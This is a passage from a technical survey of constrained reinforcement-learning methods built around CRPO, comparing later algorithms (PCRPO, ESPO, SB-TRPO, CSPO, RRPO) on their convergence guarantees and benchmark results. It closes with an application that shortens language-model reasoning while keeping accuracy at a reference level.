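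The plain primal-dual method is slow because the best policy for given multipliers can change abruptly as the multipliers change. Li and colleagues reward the policy for keeping some randomness, so that the best policy changes smoothly, and penalise large multipliers. They can then update the multipliers by Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which builds up momentum over successive steps. Each update requires solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem almost completely. The method returns a single policy, built by averaging how often the run's policies visit each state and take each action there.

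### Guarantees for the last policy

Practitioners usually deploy the last policy of a run, which a guarantee about an average does not cover. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists two further problems with drawing a policy at random from a run. The system has to store every intermediate policy, and any one of them may violate the constraints significantly. The second is much less serious for CRPO, because N₀ contains only policies that passed the test. However, CRPO's last policy has no guarantee of its own, because the algorithm may still be oscillating when it stops.

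Several recent primal-dual methods have guarantees for the last policy because they add regularization terms that damp the oscillations. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on the square of the multipliers. The method handles several constraints, as well as continuous states and actions. It also works if the designer trains a randomised policy and switches off the randomness before deployment. The proof assumes gradient domination, which means roughly that the gradient can be small only near a global optimum. Lu and colleagues note that the rate they list for an earlier version of this method depends on constants that may be unbounded.

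Lu and colleagues regularize both the policy and the multipliers. With one policy update for each multiplier update, their method needs about ε^(−3.5) updates to bring the last policy within ε of the optimum and of the limits. With K policy updates for each multiplier update, the exponent becomes −(2 + 3/2^K), or about −2.4 for K = 3. Unlike most earlier results of this kind, theirs does not assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

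The table compares the tabular results, ignoring logarithmic factors and the samples needed to estimate values.

| Method | Updates for an error of ε | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| *CRPO* | ε⁻² | random member of N₀ |
| Primal-dual with NPG (Ding and colleagues) | ε⁻² | average over all iterations |
| Accelerated primal-dual (Li and colleagues) | ε⁻¹ | one policy built from averaged visit frequencies |
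| Regularized primal-dual, one policy update at a time (Lu and colleagues) | ε^(−3.5) | last policy |
| Regularized, with the policy problem nearly solved each time (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻² | last policy |

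## How has CRPO performed, and what have later methods changed?

Xu, Liang and Lan tested CRPO on two small control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments, and gave each task two costs. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. It earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in five narrow zones of the track, and the other counts the steps when the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent applies torque to the joint of a two-link pendulum for 500 steps and earns a reward of 1 whenever the free end is at a set height. One cost counts the steps when the agent applies torque in a particular direction while the first link swings anticlockwise, and the other does the same for the second link.

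*CRPO* compares three methods, all built on TRPO: CRPO with η = 0.5, a primal-dual method, and plain TRPO, which ignores the costs. The primal-dual method's multipliers started at zero. The researchers tried several step sizes for them and reported the best one for each task, 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot.

Over 10 random seeds, CRPO earned more reward than the primal-dual method and brought the costs below their limits sooner, then held them almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method satisfied the limits by the end of training, but earlier it enforced them too strictly at some times and too loosely at others. Plain TRPO earned the most reward but exceeded the cost limits.

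On Acrobot, tolerances η of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 gave almost identical learning curves, which Xu, Liang and Lan took as evidence that η needs little tuning. However, each cost can reach 500 in an Acrobot episode, so even a tolerance of 10 is comparatively small. In the one-state example, where the limit is 1, a tolerance of 10 would disable the constraint.

This test covered two small tasks and only one competitor that took the constraints into account. It did not include CPO or the PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke and colleagues had published in 2020 to fix slow multipliers. The researchers tuned the multipliers' step size but not their starting value, and Achiam and colleagues had already found that starting at zero leaves an agent almost unrestrained at first. Some of CRPO's early lead may therefore come from the multipliers' starting value.

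### Swings between reward and cost

The main criticism of CRPO is that near a limit, reward steps and cost steps can keep undoing each other's progress, as they did in the one-state example. This wastes training steps.

Gu and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting gradients. Let g_r be the gradient that raises the reward and g_c the one that lowers the cost. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, a small step along either one makes the other objective worse.

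Their remedy, projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO), replaces the single threshold with a band around the limit. Above the band it takes a cost step, and below the band a reward step. Inside the band it works on both objectives at once. If the gradients do not conflict, it follows their average, (g_r + g_c)/2. If they do, it first removes the conflicting part of each:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c/|g_c|²) g_c

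g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_r·g_c/|g_r|²) g_r

It then follows the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺. Since g_r⁺ is at right angles to g_c, a small step along g_r⁺ raises the reward and leaves the cost almost unchanged. Likewise, a small step along g_c⁺ lowers the cost with almost no effect on the reward.

Gu and colleagues justify the projection by proving that, for conflicting gradients, it gives a longer step than the plain average. This argument is weak on its own, because if g_r and g_c have the same length, both averages point in the same direction and a larger step size would have the same effect. The projection matters more when the lengths differ. For example, if g_r is three times as long as g_c and the angle between them is 120 degrees, the reward gradient dominates the plain average. A small step along the plain average then raises the cost, while a small step along the projected average improves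 both objectives.

If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the policy stops moving. This happens in the one-state example, where reward and cost always rise together. With a band from 0.9 to 1.1 and a start at p = 0.8, PCRPO takes the same six cost steps as CRPO and then stays at a cost of 1.093. From p = 0.2, it stops as soon as it enters the band from below, with a reward of 0.907, although the best policy within the limit earns 1. PCRPO avoids the oscillation, but its result depends on the width of the band and the side from which the policy enters it.

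The convergence theorem for PCRPO excludes the case where g_r and g_c point in exactly opposite directions. It also proves less than CRPO's theorems. The proof treats g_r + g_c as the gradient of a single objective, reward minus cost, and shows that small steps with exact gradients increase that objective. A policy can keep increasing it without approaching the best policy that satisfies the cost limit.

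### How PCRPO compared with CRPO

Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on two tasks from Safety-MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks that they built. In the first, a walking robot earned reward for speed and incurred costs for the effort of its movements, with a cost limit of 40 and a band from 35 to 45. In the second, a humanoid robot had to stand up, with a cost limit of 1,200 and a band from 900 to 1,500. PCRPO did better than CRPO on both reward and cost in both tasks. But training ignored the costs for the first 640,000 steps, so the tests do not show how quickly either method would have made an untrained policy safe.

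In further tests on the walking robot, a fixed band of 20 on either side of the limit led the cost to settle at the edge of the band. When the band narrowed to zero during training, the cost converged to the limit and the reward remained good. Narrowing the band is therefore a sensible default, but it still requires choosing a starting width. Gu and colleagues used different widths for different tasks and made some bands one-sided, which gives up part of CRPO's advantage of having little to tune.

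### Collecting more data when gradients conflict

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) keeps PCRPO's band but changes how much experience the agent collects before each update. Its method, Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), collects more than the default amount when the two gradients conflict and less when they do not. The reasoning is that balancing two opposing objectives in one step requires accurate gradients, while rougher estimates are enough when both gradients point in similar directions.

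On three Safety-MuJoCo tasks, ESPO used between 5.1 and 6.2 million samples, while CRPO and PCRPO each used their fixed training budget of 8 million. ESPO therefore used 22% to 36% fewer samples over a whole run, but the reduction in training needed to reach a given level of performance could be larger or smaller. On the two tasks that the main text describes in detail, ESPO also earned more reward and kept to the limits better.

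In the same experiments, CRPO optimized reward in only 35.6% of its steps and switched to reducing costs in the rest. ESPO optimized reward in 99.4% of its steps, but this figure includes steps that optimized reward and cost together. ESPO therefore rarely took steps that left reward out, but it did not necessarily put almost three times as much weight on reward as CRPO did.

ESPO has a convergence theorem for the tabular setting, with the same 1/√T rate as CRPO's. The theorem also covers PCRPO, which previously had no convergence guarantee. Like CRPO's theorem, it applies to a policy drawn at random from the run, whereas the practical version of ESPO returns the last policy.

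The PCRPO and ESPO papers both tested CRPO on Safety-MuJoCo but tested multiplier-based methods on a different benchmark, Omnisafe, so neither compares them directly. The ESPO paper nevertheless says that three of those methods generally perform better than CRPO, citing earlier work by Milan Ganai and co-workers. The three include PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO. The PCRPO paper, by contrast, calls CRPO a strong baseline that outperforms several leading methods, such as the primal-dual method.

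### Zero-cost problems and faster multipliers

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that CRPO and PCRPO are poorly suited to problems with hazards so serious that no positive cost limit makes sense. If violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, they expect both methods to use almost all their updates to reduce cost and to learn little about the task. They did not test either method, because they considered the code unavailable. Their evidence comes from related methods such as CPO, whose recovery step resembles CRPO's cost step.

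They give a small example in which CPO gets stuck. In terms of the hospital robot, suppose it must enter a corridor to make a delivery and can then turn into a hazard or away from it. The best policy always enters and always turns away. But with a cost limit of zero, CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter, because entering more often would raise the expected cost as long as the robot might turn into the hazard. CRPO's tabular theorem implies that CRPO does not get stuck this way if its value estimates are accurate. Its tolerance lets reward steps resume once the cost is small, so the robot can then learn to enter more often. However, CRPO may return a policy with a small positive cost, which a zero limit is meant to prevent.

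SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a set fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues set the fraction to 75% and compared the method with ten others on seven simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. In one task, a car-like robot had to reach goals among hazards. CPO completed 82% of episodes without cost but had an average reward of −0.89, while SB-TRPO completed 66% without cost and averaged 2.1. On another task, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that CPO spent much of its time in recovery. This makes the criticism of CRPO plausible, but only a direct test could confirm it.

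Work on multipliers has meanwhile weakened CRPO's original selling point, its quick response to violations. The method in *CSPO*, published in June 2026, replaces the multiplier λ in the policy update with

λ + k·max(0, violation),

where k is larger if the cost responds only weakly to changes in the policy's parameters. The extra term acts as soon as the cost exceeds its limit and disappears as soon as the cost is acceptable, while λ itself continues to adjust slowly. A primal-dual method can therefore react immediately too, although some delay remains because λ still takes time to fall.

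The CSPO paper compares CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, but it neither tests nor cites CRPO. It does test a PID Lagrangian method, which *CRPO* did not. With a cost limit of 25, the PID method earned more than CSPO on a running task (2,798 compared with 2,008) but less on a navigation task (6.2 compared with 27.1). Both methods met the limit on both tasks. Because results can vary this much between tasks, comparing CRPO with a PID method on Cartpole and Acrobot alone would have shown little about which is better in general.

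### Uncertain dynamics

A simulator never matches the real world exactly. Robust reinforcement learning accounts for this by defining a set of possible transition probabilities and judging each policy by its worst-case performance over that set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* adapts CRPO to robust problems with constraints. Its method, RRPO, avoids Lagrange multipliers because the duality gap can be positive in these problems.

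The paper proves this with an example that has two states, A and B. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in A. It must also collect a minimum discounted total of a second quantity, which it receives only in B. From A, it can stay or try to move to B, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B, it always returns to A.

The worst-case success probability is 0.75 for the reward, because the agent then spends more time away from A, and 0.25 for the second quantity. Because these worst cases differ, no single set of visit frequencies determines both totals, and the convexity argument that closes the gap in ordinary constrained MDPs no longer applies.

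With γ = 0.5 and a required minimum of 0.1, the best policy tries to move about 42% of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.727. No multiplier brings the dual bound below 1.755, so the gap is about 0.027. The paper gives a gap of 21/22, but for a required minimum of 1, which no policy can meet because the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9. The example still proves that the gap can be positive, though it is small when the requirement is achievable.

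The paper also notes that primal-dual methods could still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive. A positive gap only removes the usual reason for expecting them to.

RRPO uses worst-case value estimates and records the reward it has achieved. If a policy passes every constraint test and its reward is near or above the recorded level, the algorithm saves the policy and updates the record. Otherwise, it updates the policy to reduce a constraint violation or, if only the reward falls short, to increase the reward. It returns the last policy it saved instead of drawing one at random. The printed pseudocode doesn't update the policy after saving it, although the reward could not keep rising without such an update.

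CRPO's proof does not depend on duality, which makes it a natural starting point for RRPO's proof. RRPO's bounds on the reward gap and the violation are of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the greatest distance between any two transition models in the set. Longer training does not remove the second term. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term because of a mistake in the proof, which was found through a discussion on OpenReview. The corrected paper acknowledges that ordinary CRPO, trained on a single model, should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore gives no clear reason to prefer RRPO to CRPO, and the case for RRPO rests on experiments.

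In the main experiment, an agent crosses a small grid and can take either a short route close to obstacles or a longer, safer one. RRPO learned the longer route, which remains safe if the agent sometimes slips. CRPO learned the short one, as expected, because its training environment had no slips. The paper reports a similar advantage for RRPO on Mountain Car, a standard control task. The experiments compare RRPO only with CRPO, so they do not show whether the duality gap causes problems for robust primal-dual methods in practice.

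### Shortening a language model's reasoning

*Constraint-Rectified Training* (February 2026), which Yingbin Liang co-wrote, applies the switching rule to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Long reasoning takes a lot of computation, but shortening it can make the answers worse. The method therefore uses brevity in place of the reward and accuracy as the constraint. It trains the model to reason more briefly as long as its accuracy is at least that of a reference model, and switches to restoring accuracy if it falls below that level.
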